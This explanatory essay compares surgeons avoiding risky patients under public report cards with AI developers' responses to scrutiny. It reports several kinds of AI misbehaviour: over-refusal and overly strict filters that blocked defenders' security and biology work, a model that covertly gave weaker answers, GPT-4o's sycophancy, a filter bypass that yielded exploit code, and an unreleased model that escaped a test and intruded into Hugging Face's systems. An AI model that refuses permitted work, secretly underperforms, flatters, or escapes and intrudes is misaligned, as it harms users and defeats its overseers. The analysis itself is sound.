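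The comparison is limited, though, because nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos the first time, so we can't tell how their performance had changed. The named companies may also have planned some of their improvements before the audit. And since the second test used the same photographs as the first, it doesn't measure how well the new software worked on the blurred and badly lit faces that customers might submit. Still, a fall from 34.5% to 4.1% is hard to explain by chance, and the companies couldn't have achieved it by refusing difficult photographs, because Raji and Buolamwini chose which ones to use.

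### What OpenAI measured after the failures of 2025

OpenAI did most of the measuring for ChatGPT. On April 25, 2025, the company updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The new version was strikingly sycophantic, flattering users and endorsing bad ideas. Users posted examples, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

OpenAI explained how this had happened in a May 2025 post, *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy*. Some of its expert testers had thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it because it did well in automated tests and users in a small trial seemed to like it. None of the tests OpenAI used to approve a release measured sycophancy. It promised to add such tests and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when other results looked good.

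When it released GPT-5 that August, OpenAI reported that sycophantic replies had fallen from 14.5% to under 6% on prompts designed to provoke them. It also reported falls of 69% among free users and 75% among paying users in early measurements of real conversations. The figures from real conversations are more useful, because few people write to a chatbot the way a test designer does. But OpenAI alone had the conversations and decided what counted as flattery.

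In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide in April after months of conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI. In October the company published *Strengthening ChatGPT's Responses in Sensitive Conversations*, which described changes it had made with the help of more than 170 clinicians. It separately added restrictions, including parental controls. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With about 800 million weekly users, that is more than a million people a week.

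According to OpenAI, the updated GPT-5 behaved as the company wanted 91% of the time on a set of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, compared with 77% for the previous version. Clinicians who compared its answers with GPT-4o's found 52% fewer undesirable answers from the updated model. Across the mental-health topics in the study, two clinicians agreed on an answer between 71% and 77% of the time.

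These improvements are probably real, because both the clinicians' ratings and the automated tests show them and OpenAI had strong reasons to fix the problem. But OpenAI wrote the standard, selected the conversations and recruited the clinicians, and outsiders can't repeat the test on the same material. The figures also measure how well the responses met OpenAI's standard, not what happened to people after the conversations.

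### Grades for whole companies

Several organisations now grade AI developers as well as their products. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, measures how much each developer discloses about its data, its models and their use. Developers get one point for each of 100 indicators they satisfy. The average score was 37 in October 2023, 58 in May 2024 and about 40 in December 2025.

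The rise in 2024 reflects some real change in behaviour. The indicators stayed the same, and developers released previously unpublished information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. But in 2023 the researchers searched for the information themselves, whereas in 2024 they asked developers to submit it, and a developer that expected to look bad could decline. The set of companies was also different.

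The fall in 2025 is even harder to interpret, because the researchers introduced more demanding indicators and graded several companies for the first time, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. The averages alone therefore don't show that developers became a third less open. Comparing companies within the 2025 edition is safer. IBM scored 95 while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14 on the same questions, so extensive disclosure was possible and some companies had not done it. Two years of public scores had evidently not persuaded every company to be open. The index also measures openness rather than reliability, so a developer could score well by publishing a great deal about an unreliable model.

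The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, grades something closer to safety. For its AI Safety Index, a panel of experts gives each company a letter grade based on its risk assessments, its plans for controlling powerful systems and other evidence. These were the overall grades in the first three editions:

| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 |
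|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | D+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C− | C |
| Zhipu AI | D | F | D |

OpenAI and Google DeepMind seem to have made steady progress, but the institute's indicators and panel changed between editions. Zhipu AI fell to an F and recovered within a year. The changes in questions and graders are a more likely explanation than a collapse and revival of the company's safety work. In the two 2025 editions, no company got better than a D for its plans to keep control of AI systems that match or surpass people, which is arguably the part that matters most to the institute.

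OpenAI changed its behaviour more clearly when it published its whistleblowing policy, after journalists had exposed the restrictive agreements it asked departing staff to sign. The press had identified a particular clause that OpenAI could remove, and former employees could check that it had. The July 2025 index gave OpenAI credit for publishing the policy, but there is little sign that the index caused the change.

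### The conditions for success

Scrutiny seems to work best when the fault is specific and the provider knows how to fix it. A restaurant can keep its food at the right temperature, and IBM could train its software on more photographs of darker-skinned women. A company that gets a D for controlling future AI systems may not know what would earn it a B, and even if it does, the work may take years.

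Outsiders must also be able to repeat the test, preferably without the provider's help. Raji and Buolamwini could do this because anyone could buy access to the software and the correct answers were known. OSHA's inspectors could return to a factory. Outsiders can test much of what ChatGPT does in the same way, since a researcher with an ordinary account can check whether it flatters people. A conversation that goes wrong over several months is much harder to reproduce, and OpenAI's figures for such cases will be difficult to check unless it gives researchers access to more data.

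The strength of the evidence also depends on the measure. Peterson and colleagues' evidence is persuasive largely because a death is hard to reclassify, while the restaurant scores are less persuasive because inspectors can be lenient. Evidence is also stronger when the criteria stay fixed, or when researchers estimate the effect of changing them, as Jin and Leslie did. The company indexes would be far more informative if each new edition also graded developers on the old questions.

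Finally, somebody has to be able to make the provider care, though not necessarily the customer. In New York it was probably other doctors and the health department, and around the factories in Johnson's study it was workers with strong unions. Many people who use a chatbot can't make its developer care, and people it harms who have never used it have even less influence. A hospital or bank that buys AI services on a large scale is in a better position, provided it asks for the results of a test it can repeat.

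## Refusing more requests after a public failure

A developer that can't fix a fault quickly can still stop its product from answering the requests that expose it. It can train the model to decline them, or it can add a safety classifier, a smaller AI system that reads the conversation and estimates how likely each request is to be harmful. The classifier blocks any request that scores above a threshold the developer chooses. Lowering the threshold is much quicker than retraining the model, so it is an obvious response to bad publicity.

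### What a stricter threshold costs

Some harmless requests look more suspicious than some harmful ones, so no threshold separates them perfectly. A stricter one catches more harmful requests but also produces more false positives. Suppose that a product receives a million requests, that 1% of them are harmful, and that its developer moves from the first of these settings to the second:

| | 95% caught, 1% false positives | 99% caught, 5% false positives |
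|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests blocked | 9,500 | 9,900 |
| Harmful requests missed | 500 | 100 |
| Harmless requests blocked | 9,900 | 49,500 |

The stricter setting blocks 400 more harmful requests but also 39,600 more harmless ones, or 99 for each additional harmful request. The share of blocked requests that are harmful falls from about half to one in six.

The rise in false positives from 1% to 5% applies to 990,000 harmless requests, while the improvement in detection from 95% to 99% applies to only 10,000 harmful ones. The tradeoff gets worse when harmful requests are rarer. If only one request in a thousand were harmful, the same change would block 999 more harmless requests for each additional harmful one caught.

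The stricter setting is still right if missing a harmful request does more than 99 times as much harm as a false positive. That is plausible for a request for help shutting down a hospital's computers, but much less so for a request for an offensive limerick. A developer that mainly fears publicity will weigh the two errors differently, as in the earlier model of cut-offs, because a miss may end up in the news, while most users who are wrongly refused will rephrase the question or give up.

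The developer can also retrain the filter to tell the two kinds of request apart, which can reduce both errors at once. But retraining takes longer, and the developer may not have time after a scandal.

### Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. The underlying model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, so Anthropic added filters. It released a version with fewer filters, Mythos 5, only to vetted organisations. The filters on Fable 5 covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competitor. When a filter flagged a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead and the user received a notice. This is milder than a refusal, though users paying for the best model may disagree. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the filters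 affected fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but diverted most requests about biology and chemistry.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately sets its filters to block a band of requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin, so that a request has to look clearly safe to get through. For Fable 5, it made this margin much wider than at any earlier launch. It expected to annoy users, and accepted that in order to release the rest of the model's abilities sooner. Anthropic took this precaution before Fable 5 had failed in public. It may have feared a scandal, but it also had good reason to fear real harm, and an outsider can't easily separate the two motives.

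The average of under 5% is also misleading because the false positives mostly affected people in a few professions. Rob T. Lee, chief of research at the security training organization SANS Institute, told the security magazine CSO that Fable 5 had passed his routine incident response and basic forensics work to the older model. Andrej Karpathy, who had just joined Anthropic, praised the release but called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy".

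One of Fable 5's restrictions was invisible to users. The model would give deliberately weaker answers to requests about cutting-edge AI development without telling the user. Anthropic disclosed this in a paragraph of the model's 319-page system card, a document about its abilities and safety tests. The company estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that researchers began protesting within hours, including some who usually side with the company. On June 10 Anthropic apologised and said it would make the safeguard visible. It also warned that users might see more false positives while it refined its filters.

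In *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals entirely. A notice doesn't by itself reduce the number of restricted requests, but it lets users count them and take the work elsewhere.

On June 12 the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's filters. The model had then identified several software flaws and written code showing how to exploit one of them.

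Anthropic complied with the directive, but its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that a narrow bypass was no reason to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people. The statement also acknowledged that many users found the safeguards too broad. Anthropic later tested other models, and all of them, including much weaker ones, could produce the same exploit code.

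The government lifted the order on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a new filter. Anthropic said the filter blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. *Ждали прорыва — получили цензуру* (roughly, "They expected a breakthrough and got censorship"; Antipov, 2026), published on a Russian security site on July 4, reported that the updated model blocked programmers' requests that posed no real threat.

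Concern for its reputation probably wouldn't have been enough to make Anthropic add the new filter. Anthropic didn't think the bypass was dangerous, and its users were already complaining about too much blocking, which was a reason to narrow the filters. But a government order had taken the product off the market, and adding the filter was apparently part of what it took to bring it back. If Anthropic's account is right, the filter did more harm than good, because attackers could get the same help from other models while programmers lost time. However, Anthropic had more to gain than anyone from describing the bypass as minor. It also said that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

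After the return, Anthropic published a list of what the cybersecurity filter should block. The list classed debugging, log analysis and incident response as harmless, so the filter wasn't meant to stop the kind of work Lee had been doing. A second group of tasks carries a low risk and tends to help defenders. Anthropic expected to allow many of these requests but still blocked a large fraction of them as part of the safety margin.

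The filters have since become less strict. On August 7 Anthropic replaced the biology filter, which had blocked almost all biology questions at launch. The company had asked experts for advice, rewritten the filter's rules to spell out which harmless uses were exempt, and retrained it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this cut diverted biology requests by about 85% in testing. Users could now ask about their lab results or symptoms, but questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model.

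Fable 5.1 followed on September 1. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), some users could expect roughly 60% fewer interruptions over cybersecurity. Part of the reduction came from a policy change that let everyone search source code for flaws, though Anthropic still blocked the same search in compiled programs, which attackers do more often. The filter also seems to have become more accurate. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the new model reports that the filter blocked far fewer defensive coding tasks than Fable 5's had, caught all the harmful examples in Anthropic's test, and resisted an automated attacker about as well as before. It was still more likely to interrupt than the filter on Opus 5, a less capable model.

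The protest over the hidden restriction changed Anthropic's policy in a day, although the restriction affected a tiny share of traffic. Far more users complained about the wide safety margin, but they waited two months for the first big improvement. Much of the difference probably arose because adding a notice is easier than making a filter accurate. The people who objected to the hidden restriction were also well-known AI researchers with large audiences, which may have helped.

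### ChatGPT and mental health

OpenAI's restrictions on ChatGPT in 2025 followed a public failure more directly. After Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August, the company said it would send conversations that showed signs of acute distress to its slower reasoning models. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would not discuss suicide with teenagers, even for creative writing. OpenAI would estimate each user's age and, when in doubt, treat the user as under 18. This is another strict threshold, since a 40-year-old novelist mistaken for a teenager can't get help with a scene about a suicide.

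On October 14 Altman wrote on X that OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of caution about mental health. He acknowledged that this made it less useful and enjoyable for many users who had no mental health problems, but said the issue was serious enough to justify the choice. He said the company now had better tools and could safely relax the restrictions in most cases.

The head of an AI company rarely says so plainly that a response to a failure made the product worse for many people. But Altman did not say how many users were affected or how much they had lost, and he was announcing looser rules that many customers wanted. The figures OpenAI published that month measure the share of undesirable answers in difficult conversations, not the loss to those users.

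More recent figures from Anthropic suggest that a model can be made safer without refusing many more harmless requests. Fable 5.1 behaved appropriately in 60% of long test conversations about suicide and self-harm on its own, and in 94% with the standing instructions that Anthropic gives it on its consumer site, claude.ai. Refusals of harmless single questions on the same subject rose from zero to 0.45%. There were few long conversations, so the 60% and 94% figures are uncertain by about 14 and 7 percentage points respectively, but the improvement is larger than that. Over-refusal could be more common in long conversations, such as one with a novelist writing about suicide, because single questions are an easier test.

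### When refusals get in the way of safety

Wrongly refusing a security team's request can cause harm. *The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026), from Cisco's security research group, describes analysts who ask a model to explain malicious code and are refused because the request resembles an attacker's. They then have to do the work by hand, possibly while the attack is still going on.

Bianco's main example is from July 2026, when an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face asked its usual commercial model to help investigate, but the model refused. The company switched to GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights that it could run itself, which delayed its response. Bianco points out that most organisations would find it much harder to change models during a crisis.

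He also argues that the filters hardly affect attackers, who can choose a model that doesn't refuse. The strength of this objection depends on how good the unrestricted models are. Bianco thinks they have closed most of the gap with the leading models. If so, strict filters on the leading models do little to stop attackers, but defenders also lose less by switching. If the leading models are still far ahead, as Anthropic says Mythos 5 was at hacking, the filters keep a valuable tool from attackers but also hurt defenders more. The objection is strongest for tasks that unrestricted models already do well, because the filters then only slow down people who obey the rules. Producing the exploit code in the Amazon report seems to have been such a task.

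These accounts show that over-refusal happens in serious work, but not how often. Bianco recommends that security teams record how often their models refuse, which would help to estimate its frequency.

### Measuring over-refusal

Researchers began to measure over-refusal with harmless questions that look dangerous. XSTest, which Paul Röttger and colleagues published in 2023, contains 250 of these, including one that asks how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a computer program. It also contains 200 similar-looking questions that a model should refuse. Meta's Llama 2, with its original standing instructions, fully refused 38% of the harmless questions.

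OR-Bench is much larger. Justin Cui and colleagues (2024) used language models to write 80,000 harmless requests that sound harmful, and tested models from several companies on the hardest of them and on a set of truly harmful requests. Models that refused more of the harmful requests also tended to refuse more of the harmless ones, so much of their apparent safety was a general reluctance to answer. The rank correlation was nearly 0.9, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

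The link looks weaker in the results that Anthropic published in September 2026. The company tested its models in seven languages on harmful requests and on harmless requests about equally sensitive subjects. It tested each model once on its own and once with the claude.ai instructions. Lower is better in every column:

| Model | Harmful answers, model alone | Over-refusals, model alone | Harmful answers, claude.ai | Over-refusals, claude.ai |
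|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 5.33% | 0% | 0.47% | 0.34% |
| Opus 5 | 3.66% | 0.09% | 1.46% | 0.47% |
| Sonnet 5 | 3.33% | 0.59% | 0.80% | 1.54% |
| Fable 5 | 3.06% | 0.01% | 0.46% | 0.59% |

Sonnet 5 refused harmless requests more often than the other three models in both settings, but it was not the safest in either. So models that refuse more are no longer reliably safer, at least among these four from one company. Within each model, though, adding the claude.ai instructions still led to both fewer harmful answers and more over-refusals.

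The instructions now cause few extra refusals for each harmful answer they prevent. At Fable 5.1's rates, they would prevent about 490 harmful answers in the earlier example of a million requests and cause about 3,400 more refusals, or 7 for each harmful answer prevented instead of 99. The real ratio is probably lower still, because most harmless requests are less sensitive than the ones in the test.

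However, the tests left out the extra filters that Anthropic uses in its products. Fable 5 has an over-refusal rate of 0.01% in the table. Anthropic also reported very low over-refusal when it launched the model, but it had tested the model without the filters, which security researchers and biologists were running into at the time. An over-refusal benchmark can only measure what users experience if it is run on the finished product and also counts answers that came from a weaker model or that the system had quietly made worse.

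### Training for safe partial answers

A model can answer part of a request rather than all or none of it. Someone who asks how much electric current sets off a firework may be planning a display or a bomb. The model could explain how licensed professionals set off fireworks and where to find the safety standards, but leave out how to build the circuit.

OpenAI began training its models to do this with GPT-5 in August 2025. Earlier training had taught them to judge the request and then either comply or refuse. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues at OpenAI describe a method that judges the answer instead. In the main stage of training, each answer gets a score for helpfulness and a score for safety, both between 0 and 1, and the model learns to maximise their product:

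reward = helpfulness × safety

With made-up numbers, a complete but dangerous answer might score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. A curt refusal might score 0.1 and 1, for a reward of 0.1. A safe partial answer might score 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6, so the model learns to prefer it. A refusal that gives a reason and suggests a good alternative also counts as somewhat helpful.

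Yuan and colleagues compared models with and without this training. The training made models more helpful and safer, particularly on requests that could serve either a good or a bad purpose, and the remaining unsafe answers were less severe. OpenAI ran these tests on its own method, but the result makes sense, because a model that can only comply or refuse has to treat every ambiguous request as either harmless or harmful.

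The supposedly safe part of a partial answer may still include too much. Without the claude.ai instructions, Fable 5.1 gave more harmful answers than the other models in the table, mostly because of questions about illegal drugs. In one test it declined to give a dose for an injection and then explained in detail how to inject more safely. Anthropic's graders counted many such answers as harmful because of the practical detail, even when the model had discouraged drug use. A nurse at a needle exchange might have graded them differently. A developer that expects screenshots of such answers has a reason to go back to flat refusals, which are easier to defend in public.

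### Users punish refusals too

Refusals also lose a developer customers, which limits how many requests it can refuse. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because its cybersecurity filters interrupted them. Anthropic relaxed the filters in the same release that cut some prices and added privacy protections for businesses. Perla's account is only one supplier's description of his users, but it fits what Anthropic did.

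The strongest evidence that developers respond to this pressure comes from NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources and regularly asks leading chatbots about false claims spreading online. Its *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that the ten chatbots tested declined to answer 31% of the time in August 2024 and never in August 2025. Over the same year, the share of answers that repeated the false claim rose from 18% to 35%.

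In the remaining 51% of responses in 2024 and 65% in 2025, the chatbot neither declined nor repeated the falsehood. So as refusals fell by 31 percentage points, good answers rose by 14 and false ones by 17. If a false answer does four times as much harm as a good one does good, as in the earlier model, the change clearly left users worse off. They would have benefited overall only if that ratio were below about 0.8.

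The chatbots became more willing to answer, but they also gained access to the web, where, as NewsGuard points out, Russian disinformation operations and others plant false stories for them to find. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) notes that both changes made the chatbots more useful and accurate for some questions. NewsGuard asks only about false claims, so its error rates are weak evidence of how chatbots handle ordinary questions, where answering more often may do much more good.

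The error rate has since fallen from 35%. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026) reports that eleven chatbots repeated false claims a little over 28% of the time. This is still well above the 18% in 2024, when the chatbots refused almost a third of the questions.

People who get a refusal usually look for the answer somewhere else, and the alternative may be worse. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) compared chatbots with search engines in a test with NewsGuard. A chatbot failed if it did nothing to challenge a false story, and a search engine failed if the relevant links on its first page offered only false information. The chatbots failed less often. A chatbot that refuses questions about such stories avoids failing, but its users may turn to a search engine that is more likely to mislead them.

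## Avoiding difficult users, topics and releases

A provider can stop serving a whole class of people or questions, and then nobody records a refusal, whereas a user who is refused at least knows about it. Heart surgeons were doing this within a few years of the first report cards. *Influence of Cardiac-Surgery Performance Reports on Referral Practices* (Schneider and Epstein, 1996) describes a 1995 survey of cardiologists and heart surgeons in Pennsylvania, which had published death rates for bypass surgery since 1992. In the survey, 63% of the surgeons said they had become less willing to operate on severely ill patients, and 59% of the cardiologists, who refer patients to surgeons, said it had become harder to find a surgeon for such patients who needed the operation.

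Yet 87% of the cardiologists also said the published rates had little or no influence on their referrals. So the surgeons seem to have turned patients away to protect their scores, even though a bad score rarely lost them business. This fits Kolstad's finding, also from Pennsylvania, that surgeons cared more about how they compared with their peers than about patient demand.

### Why risk adjustment isn't enough

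Pennsylvania and New York both used risk adjustment, which should have given surgeons less incentive to avoid sick patients. Dranove and colleagues give three reasons why a surgeon might still avoid them.

A surgeon knows more about a patient than the state's form records. The form may record that a patient has diabetes but not how bad it is. Suppose the state's formula gives a patient a 5% chance of dying, but the surgeon can see that she is frail and that her real chance is 8%. He can expect a better score if he turns her away.

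Weak surgeons would have a further reason to avoid very sick patients even if the form recorded everything. Suppose that a good surgeon loses 1% of healthy patients and 5% of very sick ones, while a weak surgeon loses 1.2% and 10%. If the weak surgeon operates only on healthy patients, a couple of hundred operations won't reveal the difference. This argument depends on skill mattering more for sick patients. Dranove and colleagues have only circumstantial evidence for that, such as the fact that sick patients will travel farther to reach a good hospital.

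The last reason is luck. Even if a formula is right on average, a surgeon can have a run of unlucky deaths, particularly if the outcomes of sick patients are harder to predict. He may lose his reputation if he falls to the bottom of the ranking by chance, while an equally lucky year would help him much less.

### The patients surgeons couldn't choose

A study of bypass patients alone can't detect harm to people whom surgeons turned away, because it leaves them out. Dranove and colleagues therefore also followed about 1.77 million elderly Medicare patients who had a heart attack between 1987 and 1994. A heart attack is an emergency, and patients nearly always stay at the hospital where they first arrive, so surgeons had almost no control over who was in this group. About one in six of the 1994 patients had bypass surgery within a year.

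To estimate the effect of the report cards, the researchers took the change in New York and Pennsylvania after the report cards began and subtracted the change in the rest of the country over the same period. The estimate is valid if the two states would otherwise have followed the same trend as the others. The researchers used hospital spending on each patient in the year before to measure how ill patients already were.

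Between 1990 and 1994, this earlier spending fell by 7% among bypass patients in New York and Pennsylvania and hardly changed among those in other states. Among heart-attack patients, it rose by 8% or 9% in both groups of states. Surgeons in New York and Pennsylvania were therefore operating on healthier people, although heart patients there were not getting healthier overall. In the full analysis, the report cards lowered the average severity of illness among patients who had bypass surgery by about 4% to 5% on this measure.

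The table gives the estimated effects on heart-attack patients in the year after the attack, in percentage points. "Sicker" patients are the 29% who had been in hospital in the year before the attack. Most of the ranges come from two assumptions about when New York's doctors began to respond, in 1991 or 1993.

| Within a year of the heart attack | Healthier patients | Sicker patients |
|---|---|---|
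| Bypass surgery | +0.8 to +1.4 | −0.1 to +0.2 |
| Angioplasty | −1.7 to −1.0 | −1.7 to −1.5 |
| Return to hospital with heart failure | −0.2 | +2.1 |
| Return to hospital with another heart attack | about −0.1 | +0.4 |
| Death | +0.1 to +0.4 | +0.4 to +0.8 |

Angioplasty, which opens a blocked artery from the inside, is the main alternative to bypass surgery. Healthier patients had more bypass operations and gained little from them. Sicker patients had fewer angioplasties and no more bypass operations, and their health got worse. The 2.1-point rise in heart failure is large, since only 9.4% of all heart-attack patients returned to hospital with heart failure in 1994. The evidence on deaths is much weaker, because only the highest estimate, for sicker patients, is statistically significant.

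The harm is suspiciously large. Even if every sicker patient who missed an angioplasty had developed heart failure as a result, that would explain at most 1.7 of the 2.1 points. Dranove and colleagues suggest that delays and other changes in care, which their data don't show, account for the rest. For example, fewer patients had any of the main heart procedures within a day of arriving. But only two states had report cards, so an unrelated change in one of them could also have distorted the result. When the researchers compared the two states only with Connecticut, Maryland and New Jersey, the effect on heart failure fell to about 1.5 points but remained significant.

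Report cards also shifted sicker patients toward teaching hospitals, which would be an improvement if those hospitals are better at difficult cases, as the researchers assume. Heart-attack patients at teaching hospitals were sicker than before, and those within each hospital became more alike in how ill they had been. Earlier spending on bypass patients' care, an indicator of how ill they had been, fell by about 17% at other hospitals but barely changed at teaching hospitals.

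Dranove and colleagues conclude that the report cards left patients worse off overall, even with the sorting. Hospital spending on the average heart-attack patient rose by about 4%, though not significantly in the comparison with the three neighbouring states. Among bypass patients alone, the share who died within a year fell by about one percentage point, similar to New York's celebrated gains. Dranove and colleagues attribute that fall to the patients being healthier rather than to better surgery.

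They also warn against reading too much into the result, because their data cover at most the first four years of the report cards. Over a longer period, weak surgeons might leave the field and others might improve, which could outweigh the early harm. A report card that covered everyone with a disease, instead of everyone who had an operation, would give surgeons less opportunity to choose their patients.

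### Stents and patients in shock

New York also began to publish death rates for angioplasty, a procedure to open narrowed arteries, in the early 1990s. *The Double-edged Sword of Public Mortality Reporting* (Zimmet, 2016) reports that about 0.6% of patients die after a planned procedure, compared with more than 40% of patients in cardiogenic shock, whose hearts have become too weak to supply the body with blood. A cardiologist can therefore expect more deaths from two patients in shock than from a hundred planned procedures.

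Few cardiologists trust risk adjustment, which is meant to prevent this. Narins and colleagues (2005), in *The influence of public reporting of outcome data on medical decision making*, sent an anonymous questionnaire to every cardiologist in New York's latest report, and 120 of 186 answered. Of these, 85% thought the adjustment didn't protect doctors who took on riskier cases, and 79% said publication had influenced some of their decisions about whether to treat a patient.

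A later survey in New York and Massachusetts asked about behaviour more directly. *How do public 'report cards' affect physicians' treatment decisions?* (2018), a summary from BIDMC, the Boston hospital whose researchers led the work, reports that 65% of respondents had at least twice avoided a procedure the patient needed because they worried about their published results. Colleagues sometimes or often pressed respondents to avoid a procedure when the patient might die, according to 59% of them. Doctors who resent report cards may have been more likely to answer. Abiomed, which funded the survey, makes heart pumps for high-risk procedures and would benefit if cardiologists did more of them.

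New York's health department shared the cardiologists' concern. In 2006 it stopped counting patients in shock, at first as a trial, and it made the change permanent in 2008. If fear of the score had been keeping these patients from treatment, more of them should now have received it. McCabe and colleagues tested this with the records of 45,977 patients who had a heart attack and went into shock between 2002 and 2012, about a quarter of them in New York. Healio's *Change in public reporting standards may lead to greater use of PCI* reports that, after adjustment for differences between patients, those in New York became 28% more likely to have the procedure, compared with 9% in California, Massachusetts, Michigan and New Jersey. The risk of dying in hospital fell by 24% in New York and by 9% in the other states. Throughout the period, however, New York's cardiologists treated a smaller share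 of patients in shock than cardiologists in the other states did.

The procedure can't explain the whole fall in deaths. Before adjustment, the share of New York's shock patients who had the procedure rose 9.2 points, from 30.5% to 39.7%, while the share who died fell 11.6 points, from 47.1% to 35.5%. Even if every extra procedure had saved a life, part of the fall would remain unexplained. General improvements in care probably contributed, since deaths also fell elsewhere. Doctors may also have begun to diagnose shock in milder cases, now that the diagnosis took a patient off the report card. A test that can document shock for the exclusion became more common among patients in shock, although doctors were using it less in heart-attack patients generally, which Zimmet mentions as a sign that they paid attention to the rule.

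Bangalore, Guo and colleagues (2016), in *Rates of Invasive Management of Cardiogenic Shock in New York*, cast more doubt on the exclusion's effect. They matched patients in New York with similar patients in Michigan, which had no report card. Between the periods before 2006 and after 2007, the share who had the procedure rose from 31% to 41% in New York and from 41% to 58% in Michigan. The gap between the states widened, though the exclusion should have narrowed it. Their sample was much smaller, with 2,126 matched patients, but comparisons with New Jersey and California gave largely similar results. The exclusion may well have helped, but 28% is too high an estimate of its effect.

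A second exclusion made no detectable difference. In 2010 New York stopped counting some patients who were in a coma after a cardiac arrest. *Management of Patients With Cardiac Arrest Complicating Myocardial Infarction in New York* (Strom, McCabe and Waldo, 2017) found that before the change, heart-attack patients with cardiac arrest were 21% less likely to have the procedure in New York than in comparison states. Afterwards they were 18% less likely, and deaths fell no faster than elsewhere. The rule covered only some of these patients, and a cardiologist in a hurry may not have known which ones would count. Or the report card may never have been the main reason for the gap.

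### Telling selection from restraint

An exclusion is better judged by who loses the service, what they use instead and whether the provider was really serving them badly than by the provider's motive. A doctor who declines to operate because he fears for his score may still be making the right decision.

For the patients Dranove and colleagues studied, the answers point to selection. Sicker patients lost angioplasty, received drugs that worked less well, and returned to hospital more often. Joynt, Blumenthal and colleagues (2012), in *Association of public reporting for percutaneous coronary intervention with utilization and outcomes*, give a less damning picture of later years. In 2010, 37.7% of elderly heart-attack patients had the procedure in New York, Massachusetts and Pennsylvania, compared with 42.7% in nearby states without report cards. Yet overall death rates did not differ, so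 many of the missing procedures may have done little good. (Some patients may still have lost a procedure that would have saved them, if others avoided one that would have killed them.)

Whether excluding users harms them depends on what they use instead. In the earlier model, a correct answer had a value of 1 and a wrong one a value of −4. If a chatbot is wrong 25% of the time for some group of users, each answer does them a net harm of 0.25 on average, and they would be better off with no answer. But suppose the developer shuts them out and they turn to a chatbot that is wrong 40% of the time. Each answer then does them a net harm of 1 on average. The exclusion has made them worse off by 0.75 per question, even though the first developer was serving them badly and its record has improved.

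Judging whether an exclusion is justified also requires a failure rate for the excluded group, which a few notorious cases don't provide. The developer often has the data to calculate that rate. A developer with good evidence for an exclusion can publish it, so failing to publish any is a reason for suspicion.

### Character.AI and teenagers

Character.AI lets people chat with invented characters, most of them created by other users. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued the company over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, which she blamed on his intimate conversations with its chatbots. According to *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), the case set off a wave of similar lawsuits.

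In October 2025 the company announced that it would end open-ended chats for everyone under 18 by November 25. It limited minors to two hours a day in the meantime, introduced age checks, and promised minors other activities, such as making videos and stories with the characters (Fortune, 2025). In a complaint against the company, the Kentucky Attorney General objected that the ban was incomplete because minors could still use other features that the complaint describes as harmful.

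The ban applied to all minors, including those who had only written adventure stories. *Teens are upset that they can't speak to Character.AI chatbots anymore* (Jones) describes their disappointment. The lawsuits allege terrible harm, but they can't show how often the chatbots harmed minors or whether adults fared any better. Still, when the possible harm is a child's death and the benefit is mostly entertainment, even a very low rate of failure can justify an exclusion. Character.AI therefore has a better case for excluding minors than a surgeon has for refusing a patient with no other hope.

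When a company shuts teenagers out, whether they are safer depends on where they go instead, and the company has little reason to find out. They might go to ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI launched in August 2026 for users aged 13 to 17. It came with stronger protections around suicide, self-harm and romantic or sexual chats, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Faces Safety Scrutiny After Introducing 'ChatGPT For Teens'* (2026). OpenAI thus chose to serve a difficult group separately instead of sending it away. But Common Sense Media, a child-safety group, tested the product, found failures in five key areas and called it an unacceptable risk (Bonifacic, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*, 2026). OpenAI also received bad publicity that it could have avoided by excluding teenagers.

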